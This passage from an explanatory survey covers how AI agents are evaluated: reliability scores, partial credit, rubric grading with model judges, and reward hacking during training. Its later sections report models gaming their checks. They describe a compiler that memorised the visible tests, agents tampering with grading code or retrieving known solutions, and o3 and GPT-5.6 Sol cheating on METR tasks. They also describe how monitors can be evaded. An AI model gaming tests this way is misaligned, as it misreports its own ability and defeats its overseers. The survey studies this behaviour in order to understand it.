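Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and made SWE-2, one of the models in the table. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. The company oversees the choice of tasks, blockers and weights, and at the launch of FrontierCode it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check those choices. The version 2.0 results, at least, show no sign of favouritism. SWE-2, which Cognition built from Kimi K3, lost 26 points, more than any other model except Kimi K3 itself, and fell from third to sixth among these eight models.

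### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of an agent's dependability, grouped into four dimensions. They borrowed the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often.

| Dimension | Measures | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs of the same task |
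| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | The success rate under each disturbance, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and whether it succeeded |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often the agent broke a constraint, and how serious the breaches were |

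The Brier score reflects both an agent's calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is high if, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is high if the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

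Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found to be sound. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. They then reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats.

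The overall reliability score is an average of three dimensions:

R = ⅓ × (consistency + predictability + robustness)

Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, with action type and order counting equally. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score. The three dimensions have equal weights, but the individual measures do not. The Brier score makes up a third of R, while outcome consistency, which indicates whether a customer's request will get the same result tomorrow, makes up a ninth.

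Safety is kept out of R. Its score is:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues reason that an average conceals rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which amounts to a gate.

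The argument is sound, but it also applies to the paper's safety score, which weights a low-level violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high-level one at 1. An agent that commits a high-level violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-level violation in 4% of runs. An airline that used safety as a gate would do better to count high-level violations separately.

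Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over the two years in which the models came out, while accuracy rose considerably. R showed moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The formula partly explains this, because tool faults and changed formats together make up two ninths of R, and most models were already near the maximum on both. But the individual measures show a similar pattern. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

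### What a reliability of 0.70 means

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, shows each measure in its own column beside the overall score. Its profiles of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sound airline tasks can be used to test whether the overall score is meaningful by itself. Both models are old, but the arithmetic would be the same for new ones.

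| | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 42.3% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Share of runs that broke a constraint | 64% | 33% |

Claude 3 Haiku completes half as many tasks as the newer model and breaks constraints about twice as often, yet its overall reliability score is slightly higher. The difference of 0.02 means little because the profiles come from different versions of the dashboard, but it is still strange that the two models score about the same. If safety counted as a fourth equal part of the score, Claude 3 Haiku would score 0.66 and the newer model 0.71, reversing their order.

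This is partly because an agent that fails regularly counts as consistent. If an agent completes few tasks, its success rate also can't fall much when its tools break, and Claude 3 Haiku did at least as well with faulty tools as with working ones. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, but it means that R, like outcome consistency alone, is uninformative unless accuracy is reported with it.

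The idle agent does nothing in every run, so it is perfectly consistent. Faults and reworded requests don't affect it, so it is also perfectly robust as long as it passes some tasks. If it always reports its true pass rate p as its confidence, its Brier score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is never below 0.75. Its overall reliability is then at least (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92. By comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 and 0.89 on the two benchmarks, according to Princeton's page for that model. The idle agent would also break no safety constraints.

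The parts of R also have different baselines, so a score of 0.5 does not mean "average" on any of them. An agent that succeeds on every task half the time gets 0 for outcome consistency. If it always says it is 50% confident, it gets 0.75 for predictability, although that confidence doesn't help the user decide which runs to trust. Claude 3 Haiku's predictability score of 0.38 is therefore much worse than this uninformative baseline, and GPT-5.5's 0.80 on the first benchmark is only slightly better.

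In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. An airline could use that probability to estimate how many complaints to expect. R is not a probability, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't meet the engineering definition, because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent or what range of requests it will face. They recommend looking at the individual measures that matter for a given use instead of relying on the average alone.

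That advice is right, and the profile supports decisions that R can't. Suppose an airline plans to have staff handle any request the agent is unsure about. The agent then needs high discrimination but can be somewhat inconsistent. If the agent will work alone, outcome consistency and safety matter most. Someone at the airline who knows how the agent will be used can set a minimum for each and reject any agent that falls short. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set such minimums before letting an agent leave a trial.

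### Pass or fail, or something in between

A plain pass rate is easy to interpret. If an agent passes 95% of a representative set of refund requests, an airline with 10,000 requests a month can expect about 500 failures. The airline can't make that estimate from an average score of 0.95, because the score might come from 500 badly mishandled requests or from 10,000 handled well but in a slightly curt tone.

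A pass-or-fail criterion also forces its author to decide whether, for example, a run without an identity check is acceptable. With a weighted average, a committee that disagrees can give the check a weight of 2 without settling the question, and the final score won't show that they disagreed.

Pass rates are also easier to compare, because a weighted score changes when someone reorganises the list. If the airline splits "explain the policy" into two requirements, each with a weight of 2, the agent that skips the explanation falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and the agent that skips the identity check rises to 0.83, although neither has changed its behaviour. A rule that every requirement must hold would give the same verdicts before and after the split.

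These advantages depend on what a pass requires. Under AgencyBench's 60% threshold, a refund run could pass with the correct decision and a polite tone even if the agent skipped the identity check and the explanation. The pass/fail result is then as vague as the average it is based on.

The case for partial credit is strongest on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, dropped the pass-or-fail scoring of its first version because an agent that achieved nothing got the same score as one that missed only a final verification step. Its tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average. The grader checks them against the final state, in no fixed order, so agents can still take different routes.

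A simple model illustrates what pass-or-fail scoring misses on such tasks. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Average partial credit | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 6% |
| 97% | 97% | 44% |
| 99% | 99% | 76% |

A team that improves its agent from 80% to 90% per checkpoint halves its errors, but the pass rate barely rises above zero. On a small set of tasks, the team might see no change in the pass rate and abandon a good idea. For stronger agents, partial credit is misleading, since an agent with 97% of the points leaves more than half of its tasks unfinished. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because an early mistake often ruins later steps, so actual pass rates would be less extreme.

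Partial credit also reduces the role of chance. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary from task to task at most as much as pass-or-fail results, and usually less. On 100 tasks, a 50% pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If graded scores on the same tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 3 points, so an evaluator can detect smaller improvements.

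Checkpoints also show where an agent fails. If it always downloads the code and builds the program but never gets the server running, its developer knows to investigate the server step. Anthropic recommends partial credit for a similar reason. It gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and considers this meaningfully better than failing immediately.

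The developer who wants to improve the agent would agree. The customer who is owed the refund gets no money in either case, and might well prefer the agent that failed at once and left time to call someone. Much of the disagreement comes from who is reading the score, and publishing both the partial score and the success rate is an easy way to resolve it. TheAgentCompany and *WebArena-Pro* both do this. In *WebArena-Pro*, a task counts as a success only when the agent meets every requirement, so the partial score can't change the success rate.

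Publishing both numbers doesn't help if the partial score rewards an agent for making things worse. Suppose a customer asks to move to a later flight, and the agent cancels the old booking but fails to make the new one. It earns half the points for completing one of two steps. An agent that did nothing would earn no points, but the customer would still have a seat. Before awarding points for steps, an evaluator should ask what would happen if the agent stopped after each one. If stopping would do harm, the task needs a gate, such as a rule that a customer who wanted to keep or replace a ticket must not end up without one.

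## Long rubrics and whether their items can be judged

Any rule for combining criteria works only if the grader can tell whether a run met each one. Code can check whether a booking changed. But if the airline asks its agent for a report on why refund requests rose last spring, no database holds a correct report to compare it with, and two good reports might have hardly a sentence in common.

Evaluators usually grade such open-ended work with a rubric. Someone who knows the subject lists what a good report would contain, one requirement per item, such as the number of requests in each month, a comparison with the previous year, and the effect of the March storms. A model judge answers yes or no for each item, and the score is usually a weighted average of the answers. This replaces one vague question, whether the report is good, with perhaps twenty narrower ones. It works only if those questions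 have clear answers that the judge can find.

### PaperBench's 8,316 requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach very far. It asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric or the authors' code, and must write a program that reproduces the results. The evaluators then run the program on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to spot results that the agent typed in rather than computed.

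Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top item is the replication of the paper's core contributions. Below it is an item for each contribution, and the rubric's writers kept splitting items until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only the items at the ends of the branches, as pass or fail. Every other item's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the top item's score is the overall score. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, about 416 per paper.

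Some of these items check whether the code appears to implement a step correctly, some whether the step ran, and some whether the result matches the paper. Matching results would be enough to define a replication, but if the rubric checked only results, an agent that wrote correct code and failed to run it properly would get no credit.

Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand. Starace and colleagues therefore used a model judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt, and tested it on human-graded partial replications of five papers. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 is high only if most of the items the judge passes deserve to pass and the judge passes most of the items that deserve it. The larger o1 reached 0.84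 at $830 per attempt.

The best agent in PaperBench's main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who held or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, based on the best of three attempts at each paper. A score of 62% would therefore have been outstanding, although it sounds mediocre.

Running o1 once on the 20 papers cost about $8,000, and grading the results cost about $1,300. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it, so grading costs about $10 per paper. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubric and 43.4% on the code items alone, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). Later work has still relied on the cheaper version. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, tested agents on a small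 part of it. *SA-Bench* (2026), a newer paper-reproduction benchmark, replaces pass or fail with five levels of credit, and its judge is instructed to prefer lower scores unless the mechanism is visible in the code.

### What a score of 0.62 means

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 931 rubric items to grade answers to 65 questions about AI research. The answers came from OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. The same answers scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, so a score means little unless the judge is named.

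A patch's score also depends on which rubric is used, even when the same model writes them all. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a model explore the code behind each task in SWE-bench Verified and write a rubric, usually with about ten items. A second model then graded 7,291 patches without running them. For 100 of the tasks, the first model wrote three rubrics independently. A patch's score differed by 0.11 on average between rubrics, so a patch that scored 0.62 with one might easily have scored 0.51 or 0.73 with another. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric.

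The score of 0.62 estimates the weighted share of the listed requirements that the patch meets, and the list may not include every requirement. It is not the chance that the patch works or the share of the job it completes. Gerek and colleagues could compare the scores with the patches' results on SWE-bench's tests.

| Patches | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 0.84 |
| The original human repairs | 0.81 |
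| Failed, but passed some of the tests for the repair | 0.72 |
| Passed all the tests for the repair, but broke other code | 0.68 |
| Passed none of the tests for the repair | 0.47 |

A score of 0.62 lies between the typical scores for failures and successes, and the two groups' scores overlap widely. About 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, while 9% of the human repairs scored below 0.5.

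Even patches that passed none of the tests for the repair earned almost half the points. One reason is that some items only require a patch to do no damage, for example by not weakening existing tests, so an agent that doesn't change the code meets them too.

Comparing patches is safer, as long as they share a rubric and a judge. In a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing patch for the same task, the passing patch scores higher about 83% of the time. This falls to 76% when the passing patch looks unlike the original repair, which suggests that the rubrics still favour one way of solving the task.

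Scores also seem to carry some information about failures. When Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen systems by the average score of only their failing patches, the order almost matched the ranking by tests passed (correlation 0.97). The stronger systems' failing patches may have been closer to correct, or the judge may have scored their code higher because it was more polished. Those patches more often passed at least some of the tests, which gives the first explanation some support.

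In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), runs with the right final answer averaged 72% on the rubric, compared with 46% for runs with a wrong answer. The benchmark uses the final answer to decide whether a run passes and the rubric only to diagnose what happened. This division is sensible because a developer can learn much more from the list of failed items than from the weighted total.

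### How often a judge is right about an item

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for measuring how reliably language models judge rubric items. It has 2,458 cases, each pairing one rubric item with one piece of an agent's work. Of these, 1,615 use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 use logs of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

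The researchers tested 18 models as judges and averaged the share of met items each accepted and the share of unmet items it rejected, so guessing scores 50. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the best judge of coding logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Human labels averaged 94.5 and 90.5 respectively when compared with the settled labels. The best models were about as accurate as trained people, even though the comparison favours the people because their own labels helped determine the settled ones. But ten of the 18 models scored below 80 on the coding logs.

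These results are for well-written items. Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the items they collected because nobody could check them reliably. One example is a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information in a rubric that gives no date.

Judges mostly erred by accepting items that the work met only in part or by adding demands that the items didn't contain. In one case, an agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused, citing a strict rule against exposing secrets. The item required the agent not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the judge accepted the run because the agent had kept the key secret.

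Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator uses the judge. Every tested model became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when a single call contained four or five items about a coding log. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The leading models made considerably different mistakes. For three of them, the average overlap in errors was only 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs.

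A judge's errors on individual items distort a rubric score in the same way that false passes and false failures distort a pass rate. If a judge gets 10.6% of met items and 10.6% of unmet items wrong, a run that meets 90% of the items scores 0.82 on average, and one that meets 65% scores 0.62. With 20 equally weighted items, independent errors would typically move the score another 0.07 up or down, compared with 0.015 for 416 items. A long rubric therefore averages out a judge's random mistakes. But if every item must pass, as in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, one wrong verdict can reverse the result.

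A longer rubric doesn't correct a judge's tendency to accept or reject items. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges, Gemini and Claude, disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of those cases, Gemini accepted the item and Claude rejected it, which is why their scores for Deep Research differed by 0.15. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a biology benchmark, four judges' scores were strongly correlated (0.90) but differed by an average of 7.6 points for the same run.

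### What a kappa of 0.53 means

The two judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but two judges who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here chance agreement was about 54%, and the judges agreed about 78% of the time. That is about 24 of the 46 possible points above chance, so kappa was 0.53. When two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. The judges disagreed about 22% of the time, so if the questions had right answers, their average error rate was at least 11%.

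The two judges agreed least on minor items, at 74.2% (kappa 0.48), compared with about 81% on supporting and core items. Minor items made up 35% of the rubric, so leaving them out would remove the least reliable third of the list but only a fifth of its total weight. The judges disagreed 28% of the time on items that called for critical analysis. They ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but their full rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 questions.

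Kappa can be low even for a judge that is usually right, if almost every run meets the item. Rao and Callison-Burch also graded a chemistry exam in which 27 of 29 students met one requirement. A judge that accepted everyone would be right 93% of the time on that item, but its kappa would be 0 because it doesn't distinguish the two students who missed the requirement from the rest.

On another item in the exam, the judge agreed with the human grader only 16% of the time. The human graders had given about two points for a full explanation or one for a partial explanation, but not both. The judge received each item separately, so it may have also given students with a full explanation credit for a partial one. Judging items one at a time keeps the judge focused, but it can hide how the items relate.

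People and models can agree much more closely. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent favours. Psychologists and a model judge graded the same 100 runs, and in 92% of them they agreed on which value the agent had favoured, or that the two were nearly tied. This figure measures agreement on whole runs, so they may still have disagreed about single items. Psychologists had proofread every rubric beforehand, and each grade came with a description of the behaviour that earned it.

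*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, reports 95.7% agreement between people and a model judge (kappa 0.89). In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers healthcare paperwork, people agreed with the judge on 93.3% of verdicts, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), the judge instead gave open-ended quality scores. Two people's scores were within 0.25 of each other 97.9% of the time, but the judge's score was within 0.25 of the human average only 68.8% of the time. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the judges did best on items that described something observable.

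### Smaller pieces, more items or more specific items

An evaluator can make grading more detailed by showing the judge less of the work at once, adding rubric items, or tailoring the items to the task. The evidence is strongest for showing the judge less at once.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges with planted faults. The researchers took runs by research agents, had a model insert one fault into each, and had two people confirm it. Each judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded only if the original scored higher. Ties counted as failures, so the success rates aren't comparable to a coin toss. The best of 14 judges succeeded in 46% of cases for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in using tools and 48% for faults in the final report. Judges therefore often failed to give the damaged version a lower score.

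The researchers then compared judging a whole run or report with judging it piece by piece. They also compared a single overall score with separate scores for general dimensions such as relevance and accuracy. The table shows how often each judge succeeded.

| Judge and material | Whole, one score | Whole, by dimension | Pieces, one score | Pieces, by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, research process | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
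| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research process | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, research process | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, research process | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4, final report | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, final report | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, final report | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, final report | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |

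Smaller pieces helped in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. Separate dimensions helped every judge assess final reports. For the research process, they helped only GPT-5.4, and only when it read the whole run. Otherwise they made no difference or lowered the success rate, by as much as 13 points for Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that a weaker judge struggles to follow a long log while keeping several scores separate.

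A judge that sees only part of an answer can miss faults that appear across the whole. Judges that read the full answer were better at noticing that it had drifted off topic, which may not be obvious from any one paragraph.

Adding items seems to matter less. Gerek and colleagues tried three rubric lengths on 44 tasks from Sphinx, a tool for writing software documentation. Rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 items separated passing from failing patches equally well, at about 75%. The tasks were small changes to one project, so larger tasks might still need longer rubrics.

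Items written for the particular task look more promising. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether judges from the Qwen family preferred a physician's answer to a bad one on medical questions. The judges were given no rubric, 5 general items (such as accuracy and completeness), 37 items shared among many questions, or items that physicians had written for each question. The question-specific items worked best, and the 37 shared items also beat having no rubric. With coarser items, judges often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties.

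The study's design makes the question-specific items look better than they would in ordinary use. Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers by having a model follow rubric items from other, randomly chosen questions, so the answers probably lacked much of what the question's own items required. Telling a good answer from a slightly worse one on the same subject is harder. Dhole and Agichtein also found that models wrote poor rubrics when given no examples, so good specific items may still require an expert's time.

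### One overall judgement by experts

The alternative to a rubric is to ask an expert which piece of work is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for tasks such as financial forecasts and legal documents, drawn from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation received the request, its background files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their choice in writing. On 220 of the tasks, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

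An expert can respond to qualities that a rubric's author didn't think to list, including structure, style and appearance. GPT-5 was especially accurate, and when it lost, the main reason was formatting. Over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Few people would think to write a rubric item about black squares before seeing one. After the researchers told the model to check how its files looked, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

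So diagnosis is still possible with an overall judgement, but it depends on the written explanations. The researchers had to sort these into categories afterwards, and they left some unlabelled because the reason was unclear. A rubric gives the same kind of information for every run, in a form that code can count.

The larger problem is how much expert time the comparisons take. Each took over an hour on average, and the researchers collected nine for each model on each of the 220 tasks. Evaluating one model therefore takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year for one person. With a rubric, experts do most of their work before the first run. After that, grading costs $66 per attempt in PaperBench and about half a cent per patch in Gerek and colleagues' study.

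Experts' preferences were also less consistent than most of the item verdicts above. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement, while chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because professionals value different things. It averages out over many comparisons, but one expert's preference is weak evidence about one piece of work. The comparison also wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

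A win rate is no easier to interpret than a rubric score. If a model matches a professional 47.6% of the time, the share of its reports that an employer could use may be higher or lower than that, depending on how good the professional's work was. For example, a report that loses to excellent work may still be usable.

Models can imitate this kind of judgement cheaply but less accurately. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and less often when it assessed capable models from OpenAI, which also made the grader. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) combined the two methods on GDPval's tasks by giving a model judge both a rubric and the professional's work for comparison. Three such judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't show how often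 they would agree with an expert.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested more directly whether a rubric brings a model closer to people's overall judgement. People ranked attempts to replicate research, and so did two judges built on the same model. One judge used a rubric for each task, and the other used a general prompt much like the people's instructions. The judge that used rubrics matched the human rankings better and was more consistent than the people were. It still disagreed with them on several tasks, and its consistency doesn't show which of them was right.

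## What happens when a criterion becomes a target

A judge that ranks reports much as people do may be good enough for comparing agents. But developers also use scores to change agents, either by training a model to score higher or by trying many versions of a scaffold and keeping the one that scores highest. The criterion then becomes a target, and a small error in it can grow.

Suppose an airline agent handles 99% of refund requests honestly and succeeds in 80% of those runs. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that a faulty grader always accepts. The measured success rate is only one percentage point too high. But if a developer repeatedly trains the agent to imitate its accepted runs, each round multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by 1.25, because the grader accepts the trick 1.25 times as often as an honest attempt (1 / 0.8).

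| Rounds of training | Runs that use the trick | Reported score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | 9% | 82% | 73% |
| 20 | 47% | 89% | 43% |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 9% |

The example assumes that honest attempts never get better. In real training they usually do, and the trick has no advantage once honest attempts always pass. Tricks therefore give the largest advantage on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

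Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a difference between the criterion and the goal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can reinforce the kind of answer a bias favours because that kind stays the same at every step, whereas noise favours different answers each time.

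Selection can have the same effect without any training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write large programs, showing them one set of tests and keeping another hidden. For a C compiler, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve the most promising version so far. One version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a version that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting in the same way.

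### Rewards that code can check

Developers usually train an agent on a criterion with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is called verifiable when code can score the attempts, as SWE-bench's tests do.

Many of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

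advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores above the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from that group.

On long tasks this happens often. In the earlier example of a task with 27 independent checkpoints, if the reward is pass or fail and the agent has an 80% chance of passing each checkpoint, about 96% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Even at 90%, 38% of groups contain none. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on long tasks stalls or collapses when rewards are both rare (or "sparse") and hard to verify.

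Partial credit makes the reward dense because most groups then contain both better and worse attempts. Another option is to have a second model score each step, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes drawbacks. Estimating a step's value by finishing the task many times from that point is impractical when tasks are long, and a model trained to predict the value can become unreliable when the agent or its scaffold changes.

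Faulty tasks waste training too. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team found many more faulty tasks among those its model never solved than among those it often solved. After the team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, training produced better results on two SWE-bench variants and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

The Qwen Team also reviewed its model's training runs for shortcuts. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Runs in which it tampered with the grading program passed only 41% of the time. These figures don't prove that the lookups caused the extra passes, since agents may look up solutions more often on some kinds of task than others, but training reinforces whatever behaviour precedes a pass either way.

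The team then trained with a monitor that read each run's log and reduced the reward for suspicious lookups. In the table, a clean pass is one that the monitor didn't flag. The figures for all passes are the sum of the clean and flagged passes that the team reports.

| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
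|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor does better on all three benchmarks when judged by the tests alone, but much worse when judged by clean passes.

However, the monitor had also become part of the target. The number of clean passes would rise whether the model had learned to avoid shortcuts or to take ones the monitor doesn't detect. The Qwen Team tried to limit undetected shortcuts by having another agent review new logs after each stage of training and add any new patterns to the monitor.

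### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argued that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also teaches it to cheat in less visible ways, and that fixing the scoring code is more robust, though harder.

METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% of runs. The rate was possibly higher because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

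o3 did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted. After one such run, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 70% when the prompt also asked it not to reward hack. METR also notes that a model earns no reward for its score in an evaluation. Cheating there is evidence of habits it learned in training.

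In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
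|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's ability. The success criterion had stopped working as a measure, even though METR had not trained the model on it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two other 2026 measurements that found high rates. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and an auditing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. These tasks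 gave agents unusual opportunities or reasons to cheat, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

### Training on a rubric

Code can't check whether medical advice is good, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, rewarded each answer by the share of rubric items it met. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has one item. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Stronger models, guided by a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 rubric items for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against them.

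In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score. Compared with training on the judge's score without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more independent evidence because those questions have known answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also graded HealthBench.

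Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from the reference answers. Training on scores from a judge with no rubric or reference answer gave 23.9% on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written from the reference raised it to 35.9%. A generic rubric, with the same items for every question, did poorly in the main experiments.

### When training finds the judge's errors

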